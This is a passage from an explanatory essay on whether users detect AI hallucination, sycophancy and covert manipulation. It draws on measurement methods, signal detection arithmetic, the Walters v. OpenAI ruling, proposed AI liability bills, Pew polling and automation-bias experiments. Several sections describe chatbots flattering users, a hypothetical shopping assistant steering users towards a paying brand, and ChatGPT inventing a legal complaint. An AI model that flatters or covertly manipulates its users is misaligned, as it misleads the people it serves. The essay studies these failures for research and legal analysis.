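# Do ordinary users recognise when AI systems hallucinate, flatter or manipulate them?

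## What it means for an AI failure to be obvious, and how recognition is measured

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that by early 2026 at least 700 million people used a leading AI chatbot or assistant every week. Some of the ways these systems fail cause harm through the user's own judgement. A system may state something false as fact (hallucination), agree with or flatter the user without good reason (sycophancy), or influence the user by hidden means (manipulation). Much of the harm depends on whether the user notices. This also matters in American product liability law, because a maker need not warn of a danger that is "open and obvious". Whether these failures fit that description is largely an empirical question, and many experiments bear on it. The experiments need careful reading because "users know about this" can mean several different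 things.

### What a user would have to notice

Hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that an AI system presents as fact, vary in how obvious they are. Language models generate text by predicting a likely next word, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) stresses that they do so without intent to deceive. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about the airline's bereavement fares, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*). To catch the error, the customer would have had to notice that the answer didn't match the facts, and a wrong fare rule reads much like a right one. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that power computers. That error is easier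 to catch, because most adults would doubt the claim without looking anything up.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user without good reason. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they plan to leave a steady job and open a coffee shop on a street that already has three, and the chatbot praises the idea as courageous. Every sentence in the reply may be true. The failure is in how the reply differs from what an impartial adviser would have said, which the user doesn't see.

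Researchers also struggle to define an impartial reply. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. In 44 of them, the model gives way to a user's factual or logical error, so the reply can be checked against the correct answer. Opinions and personal quarrels have no agreed correct answer, so researchers need another standard. Some ask whether the model moves further towards the user's view than an ideally rational agent would on the same evidence; others compare its advice with answers from a crowd of people. The choice of measure can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on one that tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice.

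Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, about 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts broadly agreed that open flattery counts as sycophancy, but they split over softened feedback, a deferential tone and the avoidance of criticism. The disagreement is more about what counts as sycophancy than about whether experts notice the behaviour, since an expert may notice that feedback is soft and consider it polite. Still, it would be odd to call a failure obvious to ordinary users when specialists cannot agree that it is a failure.

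Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works by hiding its aim or bypassing the person's judgement. For example, a user asks a shopping assistant for the best running shoes under $100, and the assistant steers them towards a brand whose maker pays the assistant's operator, without saying so. The shoes may be decent and every claim about them accurate, so the user would have to notice the hidden aim, which checking the facts will not reveal. If the assistant disclosed the payment, the same recommendation would be open persuasion, which the user could discount. A chatbot that openly argues for a tax cut is not manipulating anyone in this sense, even if it changes their minds.

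### The legal test

American courts judge whether a danger is open and obvious from the point of view of the ordinary user. In *Glittenberg v. Doughboy Recreational Industries*, Justice Boyle (1992) set out the test for the Michigan Supreme Court in the cases of three men paralysed by headfirst dives into above-ground pools. The test is objective, and a danger meets it if the dangerous feature is "fully apparent, widely known, commonly recognized, and anticipated by the ordinary user". What a particular plaintiff knew matters only later, when the court asks whether the missing warning caused the injury. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger is obvious, a jury decides. The ruling concerned simple products, whose essential characteristics are all in plain view, and a chatbot hardly fits that description. But the same kind of question applies to chatbots, and evidence about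 typical users answers it better than the story of any one careless or careful person.

Boyle also quoted a treatise that counts a danger as open if it is visible, well known, or discernible by casual inspection. These tests give the same result for shallow water but can give different results for AI, because it may be well known that chatbots invent things even when a casual reader can't see the invention in a given answer. The plaintiffs in the pool cases made a similar point when they argued that people do not generally know a dive into shallow water can paralyse. The court replied that knowledge of the general danger was enough. A chatbot maker would probably make the same argument, and a user's lawyer would probably answer that a swimmer can see the water is shallow, unlike a user reading an invented answer.

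In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, a 1999 case about a meat grinder without its safety guard, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reasoned that a worker may recognise a machine's obvious danger and still not know that there is a safer way to use it. The court compared two road signs, one warning of a steep grade that any driver can see and the other directing drivers to a detour.

### Awareness, detection and resistance

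*General awareness* is knowing that AI systems can fail in a certain way, as when someone tells a pollster that chatbots make things up. *Detection* is noticing the failure in a particular answer or conversation, for example by thinking that a date cannot be right. *Resistance* is not being influenced by the failure, whether or not one noticed it.

People can easily know about hallucinations without catching one in their own work under time pressure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They have an interest in it because they are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, but experiments point the same way. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a message designed to lower people's trust in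 AI-generated information in advance. The message lowered trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of the specific AI-generated falsehoods on people's reasoning, according to the summary by Blanchard and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people responded. Those who relied on the chatbot most had a habit of hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it anyway, which comes close to detection without resistance. Resistance without detection is also possible. Someone who distrusts every chatbot will reject false answers without spotting anything wrong with them, and will reject true answers too. A researcher who counts only the rejected errors will overestimate that person's ability to detect them.

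The published evidence focuses heavily on the last step in the chain. Blanchard and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, into scepticism, verification and reliance, and they note that a user may try to verify an answer and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their overview examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers have therefore often inferred what users noticed from what users did.

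### How researchers measure each

Surveys are a cheap way to measure general awareness, but they record what people believe about themselves. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which asked people to perform a task. Respondents may also not realise that a question about AI applies to their own habits. Shao cites a survey in which 99 percent of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64 percent realised it.

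To measure whether people recognise hallucinations, researchers usually plant errors in an AI's answers and see whether participants accept or reject them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* traces this design to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and can then keep or change their own. Planting errors can be difficult. When Peh and colleagues instructed a current model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the deception to participants. They instead used code to insert errors into the model's replies.

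People can make two kinds of mistake in such a task. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong AI advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. (A related term, *automation bias*, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, whether by acting on its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag.) Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that counts it only when a person abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This excludes people who were wrong from the start and accepted different wrong advice. Studies also use different denominators, so their rates can seldom be compared directly.

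A low average can also hide cases where people are misled much more often. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to be helped, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right at first. When both systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10 percent.

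*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had people make a decision in steps, usually by answering once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Few people use a chatbot that way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how researchers can estimate how often people accept advice they see from the start, by comparing them with a control group that answers without AI. Suppose 50 percent of the control group get a question right, and 70 percent of those given correct advice do. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points out of a possible 50, so the estimated acceptance rate is 0.40.

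Another weakness of asking users to judge every answer is that it prompts the checking the task is supposed to measure. Blanchard and colleagues note that in ordinary cooperative conversation, people seldom assess the truth of what they hear unless something triggers them to. These experiments probably show what users can detect when asked, which is likely to be more than they notice during an everyday task such as booking a flight.

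To measure whether people recognise sycophancy, researchers often randomly assign them to a flattering or a neutral version of the same chatbot, then ask how objective or biased it seemed. If the two groups give similar ratings, the flattery probably went unnoticed. But people may base their ratings on how much they liked the chatbot. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues describe, Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable and better regarded, while the one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. A rating scale could therefore detect the effect of validation but miss that of one-sided facts.

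To measure resistance to influence, researchers ask participants for their opinion before and after a conversation with an AI, then compare the change with that in a control group who talked to a neutral assistant or to none. Without the control group, ordinary drift in opinion would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. A change in opinion does not by itself prove manipulation, because a good, open argument also changes minds, and some people change their minds knowing that the assistant is trying to influence them. Careful researchers therefore also ask participants whether they thought the assistant was pursuing an aim of its own.

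Trust is distinct from recognition. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and a person can have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway. *Trust calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task. High trust in a system that is nearly always right is well calibrated, but it does not help the user pick out the rare wrong answer.

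### Suspicion and discernment

Counting the errors people catch is not enough, because people can also flag correct answers as wrong. If a user reads 100 AI answers, 10 of them wrong, and flags 6 of the wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones, the *hit rate* is 0.60 and the *false-alarm rate* is 0.20.

Signal detection theory splits this performance into two parts. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, and *response bias* is how ready the person is to call any answer wrong. The usual picture, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people who work with automated aids, has two overlapping bell curves. One shows how suspicious the right answers look to the user, the other how suspicious the wrong ones look. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard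 deviations. The user flags everything beyond some cut-off, and response bias describes where that cut-off sits. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ 0.29

A positive c means the user is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means the user is quick to flag them. The company then adds a warning that answers may contain errors, and the user reviews another 100 answers with the same share of mistakes.

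| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Right answers flagged (of 90) | 18 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The warning made the user more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user caught two more errors but also rejected 18 more correct answers. A study that reported only overreliance would count this as a success, because the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 40 to 20 percent. But underreliance, the share of correct answers rejected, doubled from 20 to 40 percent. If acceptance is a fair gauge of trust, calibration also got worse, because the system was right 90 times in 100 and the user went from accepting 76 answers to accepting 56.

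The trade is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than nine needless rejections, which may well be true for drug doses and surely is not for film recommendations. As a general rule, Peh and colleagues say people should require more evidence before flagging an error when errors are rarer or false alarms do more harm, and less when missed errors do more harm. They also warn that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and scoring responses to both.

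Some researchers reverse the labels, as in *Beyond AI advice*, where a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. This reverses the sign of the bias but leaves d′ unchanged. Results are also harder to interpret when a test contains few errors. With ten errors, catching one more raises the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a perfect score makes d′ infinite unless the researcher applies a correction.

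The same measures are used outside AI. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies them to people sorting images of hazardous and safe scenes, so recognition of chatbot errors and of physical hazards could in principle be compared on one scale. Yet few studies of AI advice report both sensitivity and response bias. Of the 18 in the overview by Blanchard and colleagues, only one is listed with both as its outcome. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) describe that experiment in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, in either a polite or a neutral tone. People with the polite version were modestly better at telling hallucinations from correct answers, and their response bias also differed.

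The same arithmetic applies to manipulation. Suppose 40 percent of people who talked with a covertly steering assistant say afterwards that it was trying to influence them, and 35 percent of those who talked with an honest assistant say the same. Then d′ is only about 0.13, and the 40 percent mostly reflects a general suspicion of chatbots.

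## The view that users already know AI can fail

In November 2023 OpenAI asked a Georgia court to dismiss a defamation suit over a false answer from ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that there was "near universal consensus" that responsible users check AI output before they use or share it. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but there is a real case for the argument. Chatbots carry notices that they make mistakes, about half of American adults use one, and anyone who uses one for long will probably notice a mistake. An adult who knows that an adviser is sometimes wrong knows enough to check, so another notice would add nothing.

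The notices OpenAI relied on mention only inaccuracy, so the view needs a different argument for flattery and covert influence. A defender could argue that adults have experience with flatterers and salespeople, and that most know companies design products to keep customers coming back. On this argument, a user who takes a chatbot's praise at face value has made a familiar human mistake, which a label would have done little to prevent.

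### When a maker need not warn

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller generally has no duty to warn about risks that should be obvious to foreseeable users, or that those users generally know (section 2, comment j). The American Law Institute published this summary of the law in 1998, and many courts consult it. The rule exists partly because a warning adds little safety when people already know the danger, and partly because people who see many pointless warnings may stop reading the ones that matter. Ausness explains in a law review article that makers of cigarettes, alcohol and fast food are generally immune from liability as long as they warn of any risks that are not common knowledge.

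The rule covers risks that are obvious *or* generally known, which helps AI developers. A developer could concede that an invented date looks exactly like a real one and still argue that users generally know chatbots invent dates. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how specifically the court describes the risk. Nearly everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, but probably far fewer know the more useful fact that a chatbot that cannot open a document may write a detailed summary of it anyway.

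Under comment d to the same section, a developer that wins this argument can still lose a design claim. Obviousness is relevant to whether a product's design is defective, but it does not by itself defeat the claim. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it, as FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* sets out. If a company could have made its chatbot much less flattering at little cost, a user harmed by the flattery could sue over the design even if every adult in the country knew that chatbots flatter. There is good reason to treat design claims differently from warning claims, because a warning is of little use to people who already know about a danger, while a safer design also protects those who know about it and forget.

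### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case produced the best-known ruling on how a reasonable person would understand a chatbot's false answer. Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued over an answer that ChatGPT gave to Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site. On May 3, 2023, Riehl pasted into ChatGPT sections of a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general, and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted in only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl tried the same link twice more, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), and eventually got a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. The real complaint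 did not accuse Walters of anything.

Riehl was unusually well placed to spot the error. He sat on the foundation's board, had read its press release about the lawsuit, had a copy of the complaint and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. ChatGPT had also given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. Within 90 minutes he knew that this answer was false too.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists the notices Riehl had received. He had agreed to the terms of use twice, once for the free version and once for the paid one, and had seen a warning when he signed up or logged in. A line directly below the box where he typed read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The company's lawyers argued that, given these notices, no reasonable person could have read the answer as describing actual facts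 about Walters. Walters replied that OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public as a research tool, so users reasonably expect its output to be factual. He argued that this was at least a question for a jury, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

The Superior Court of Gwinnett County had refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without giving reasons. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Cason found that "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and had received repeated disclaimers, would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it (quoted in Eric Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation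 Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Cason also cited ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the complaint was filed.

The disclaimers also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a product that the company knew would hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, and cited OpenAI's efforts to warn users as part of the evidence that it had taken care. Walters also lost on damages because he had conceded that he suffered none.

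Developers can fairly cite the ruling to show that notices affect what a reasonable user believes. It gives much weaker support to the claim that hallucinations are open and obvious. Cason had to decide what the answer conveyed to one reader, and her reasonable user has Riehl's experience and has seen the same warnings. But in the Michigan pool cases, Justice Boyle asked about the ordinary user. An ordinary user who asks for a summary of a legal complaint usually hasn't read it, doesn't know the people in it and doesn't have the real document to hand.

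The ruling also depends on warnings that OpenAI gave, whereas comment j excuses a maker who gave none. A developer can argue that the danger is obvious and that it warned users anyway, but proving that it gave a warning does little to show that the danger was obvious. Putting a warning under every text box may even suggest that the company thinks some users need one, although companies often post warnings just to protect themselves legally. OpenAI's own descriptions of the errors are also hard to reconcile with the claim that they are generally obvious. Its lawyers called the answer Riehl received "obviously erroneous", but when the company first released ChatGPT it cautioned that the system sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." A plausible-sounding answer can be obviously wrong if the reader already knows the truth.

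Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. The AEI article defends the outcome because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and gives journalists a reason to verify what they publish. One could accept this argument about who should do the checking and still think that many users have no idea they need to check. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that the court's assumption about users may become harder to sustain as people rely on AI in everyday and professional decisions. Growing use could also support the assumption, because more people will have seen a chatbot make a mistake, although more will also have come to treat it as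 an ordinary source of information.

### Obviousness in proposed AI laws

Lawmakers have begun to write the open-and-obvious rule into bills about AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. A developer would not be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable risk "that is open and obvious to the user of the covered product". Courts would consider the characteristics and common knowledge of ordinary users. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill's rules on warnings as close to traditional product liability law. Unlike comment j, however, the exception does not separately mention generally known risks, so a developer would have to bring in general knowledge through the reference to what ordinary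 users know. The exception applies only to claims about warnings, so a user could still sue over a dangerous design, much as under comment d.

The bill treats minors differently, providing that "a risk shall be presumed to not be open and obvious to a user" under 18. The National Law Review misstates this as a weaker rule, under which a risk "cannot be presumed" open and obvious to such users. That rule would only stop a court from presuming that the risk was obvious, whereas the bill requires the court to presume that it was not, unless the developer shows otherwise. The bill does not specify what evidence would overcome the presumption. Its findings refer to teenagers who died after "being exploited" by a chatbot, which suggests why the sponsors wanted the presumption.

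Two state bills from February 2026 have similar provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3502, would excuse a developer from warning about a danger that is open and obvious or that the user knew or should have known about. That is broader than the federal exception and closer to what OpenAI argued in Georgia. The bill presumes that a danger is not open and obvious to users under 17. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), House Bill 712, has an equally broad defence but limits it to cases where the user was at least 17. A developer in Maryland therefore could not use the defence if the user was 16, however well the teenager understood the risk. The federal bill would give 17-year-olds special protection, but the rules on obviousness in the two state bills would not.

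These are the provisions as introduced. The federal bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists no later action. If a legislature passed one of these texts, courts would still need evidence about ordinary users, because no version specifies which AI failures adults recognise.

### What polls show about awareness

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent survey evidence. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 96 percent had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26 percent in late 2022 to 48 percent. For chatbots, 87 percent had heard at least a little, up from 72 percent in August 2024. A developer could reasonably argue that people already know the flaws of a product this familiar.

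Pew also asked adults who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them. Forty-five percent said a major reason was that they did not trust the information to be accurate, and another 30 percent said this was a minor reason. Non-users make up 51 percent of adults, so about 38 percent of all American adults avoid chatbots and give inaccuracy as at least part of the reason. These people know about the risk of false answers without needing a warning.

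But these are the wrong people for the legal test, which is about users. People who distrust chatbots are more likely to avoid them, so users probably trust them more than the public as a whole does. The most striking figure in favour of common knowledge is therefore weak evidence about the people who receive the false answers. None of the survey's published questions covers how accurate users think chatbots are, but 58 percent of users think chatbots make them better informed, while 10 percent think the opposite. Among users, 86 percent search for information with a chatbot and 42 percent get medical advice from one. These figures don't prove that users are unaware of errors. People also consult weather forecasts they know to be fallible, and a tool can be wrong quite often and still leave its users better informed overall.

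The way Pew asked the question may also have raised the figure. Respondents were shown the statement "I don't trust them to give accurate information" and rated it as a reason, so some may have agreed with a worry they wouldn't have raised themselves. (Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60 percent.) People can also hear a lot about chatbots without hearing that they invent things, because much of what people hear about AI concerns jobs, schools or the stock market.

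Some people may not connect what they know about AI with what is on their screen. In the same survey, 60 percent of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they did. People who don't realise that an AI system wrote a paragraph cannot apply any doubts they have about AI to it.

The published Pew questions offer almost no evidence about whether people recognise sycophancy or manipulation. In the closest one, 59 percent of adults said they had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This is weak evidence that people are already on guard against hidden influence, because a person can distrust technology companies over privacy or layoffs without ever suspecting that a chatbot is steering their choice of running shoes.

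### Knowing the risk without knowing the mechanism

The main objection to this view is that even a perfect poll of users would measure only general awareness. A person may agree that chatbots make mistakes but misunderstand how they produce answers, and so expect the wrong kinds of mistakes. For example, someone who imagines that a chatbot looks up answers in a huge library would expect gaps and out-of-date facts, but would take a precise reference as a sign that the system had found something. A system that generates text by predicting likely words can produce a precise reference as easily as a vague one.

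When Riehl asked ChatGPT for the complete text of the complaint, it supplied one, according to Walters's court filings as reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The whole text was invented, including the case number. To someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a library, a full legal document with a case number would look like strong confirmation of the summary. Riehl was a frequent user, and he had pasted in the link again after ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. He may have been testing it, or he may have thought, as many people would, that ChatGPT must have read the document because it went on to summarise it.

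In its survey, Pew asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29 percent mentioned chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, and 6 percent generative AI or large language models. The public therefore has no single picture of AI, although first associations are a poor guide to how people think a chatbot works.

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that users can know about a danger without understanding its cause. Swimmers can know not to dive into shallow water without knowing anything about the spine, and most drinkers could not explain what alcohol does to the liver. In product liability law, the test is whether users recognise the danger, and they have never been required to understand the mechanism. So misconceptions about chatbots do not by themselves show that hallucinations are a hidden danger.

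The view that users already know AI can fail is less convincing when people need to understand the cause of a danger to know where it lies. A swimmer can judge the danger by looking at the water, but a chatbot user needs to know that false answers are more likely when, for example, they ask about an obscure person, request an exact citation or refer to a document the system can't open. OpenAI's notice warned of errors about "people, places, or facts", which covers almost anything a user might ask and so doesn't help them tell when to be careful.

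Users could also learn these cues from experience, as people learn which colleagues exaggerate, but they learn only from the errors they catch. A user who has caught several absurd answers but missed the believable errors may conclude that chatbot errors are easy to spot. Such experience would raise the general awareness that polls measure, while making the user less careful with answers that look right. Experiments that plant errors can measure how often people miss the believable ones.

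A mistaken picture of chatbots may matter even more for sycophancy than for factual errors. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a reference work may still check a date or a dosage, because they know reference works contain errors. But they wouldn't expect a reference work to flatter them, so they would have little reason to suspect that a chatbot's praise for their business plan was undeserved.

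## The view that people overlook failures they know about

A user who understands how a chatbot works can still miss its mistakes. This second view comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Since the 1990s, researchers have given people automated aids that occasionally fail, often after telling them that the aids can fail. Many participants have followed an aid when it was wrong, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Chatbot users may well behave the same way.

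Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field two of its basic terms in a 1997 paper. *Misuse* is relying on automation without regard for its limits, and *disuse* is failing to use automation that would have helped. These terms correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance, though they describe how a person generally works with a machine more than how they respond to one piece of advice. A related term, *complacency*, means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working.

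### Following an aid that the gauges contradict

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

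Of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong direction for six others. Missing an event because the aid did not flag it is an *error of omission*, and following a wrong direction is an *error of commission*. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

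| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong direction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 in the third row follows by subtraction from the other figures.) With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed, so they still gave more correct responses overall.

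Ignorance of the aid's limits cannot explain these errors. Afterwards, the students estimated on average that the aid had announced about 81 percent of events, when it had announced 94 percent. They followed it despite thinking it was worse than it was. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. It is unclear whether the more distrustful students did better, because the report's table and text give opposite results.

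The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nobody's safety depended on their performance, so some may have decided that checking every direction was not worth the effort. This explains the errors of commission better than the errors of omission, since students without an aid noticed nearly all of the same events while doing the same joystick task.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation in a 2010 review. When several tasks compete for people's attention, which is limited, people take it away from whatever seems to be running well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises the review as attributing both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention, with the tendency to skip checks strongest under heavy mental load.

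An operator with a new aid checks its first few diagnoses and finds them all correct. According to Lee and See's theory of trust in automation, people adjust their trust to their experience of a system, so the operator comes to trust the aid more. Because checking takes time and has found no errors, the operator skips a check. Nothing bad happens, and skipping checks becomes a habit, which some researchers call "learned carelessness". The more reliable the aid, the longer the habit can grow before anything corrects it. When the aid finally fails, the operator isn't expecting it and may not be looking. Casner, who studied how pilots' attention drifts while they supervise automation, told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable.

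Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested parts of this account. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to reveal their readings. They had learned to make these checks in training. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid displayed a wrong one.

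In the first experiment, up to half of the students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 93 percent of those without one identified the fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

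Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

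Eleven people is a small group, and the other 77 students caught the error. The result still matters because nearly all of the 11 failed to notice the error, even those who checked superficially. Almost half of the 11 had opened the right readings, so a researcher who recorded only that would have counted them as careful.

The same experiment gives less support to the idea that a long run of successes makes people careless. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what the theory implies. Manzey and colleagues point out that carelessness may take months to develop, in which case a few hours in a laboratory would not reveal it.

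Even if rare failures are harder to notice, a more reliable aid can still be safer overall. Suppose one aid is wrong 10 times in 100 and its user misses a fifth of the errors, while a better aid is wrong once in 100 and its user misses three fifths. The first user accepts two wrong answers per 100 and the second accepts 0.6. A court asking whether a danger is obvious would care about the share of errors missed, while someone choosing which aid to buy would care more about the total number of wrong answers accepted.

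### What made people notice more

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students to see what would reduce these errors. Some worked alone and some in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges, and told another group that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction the aid gave.

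Neither the second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a difference. Students who had to check followed 3.31 of the six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who merely could, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training about the errors themselves reduced the average to 2.59, though Skitka, Mosier and Burdick stressed that it did not reduce errors of omission. This fits the attention account, because a wrong direction gives a trained person something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid misses.

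In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious, so the finding doesn't show that an employer could make pilots equally careful by demanding it.

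Professional skill did not reliably protect pilots either. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots using an aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. They made more good decisions than pilots without the aid when its advice was correct, but did worse when it was incorrect, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem.

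Seeing the aid fail was the most effective remedy in these experiments. In the life-support simulation, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier. After an early failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust, yet they continued to check 97 percent of the necessary readings, against 92 percent for students who hadn't seen a failure.

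This partly supports the first view, that users already know. But the life-support simulation made its failures visible, because the warning light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair. A chatbot gives no such signal, so its users learn only from the errors they notice.

A developer sued for failing to warn users could cite these experiments, because a reminder to verify did not help people who already knew the aid was fallible. A plaintiff who claims the design was defective could also cite them as evidence that users' lapses are predictable.

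### Professionals working with AI

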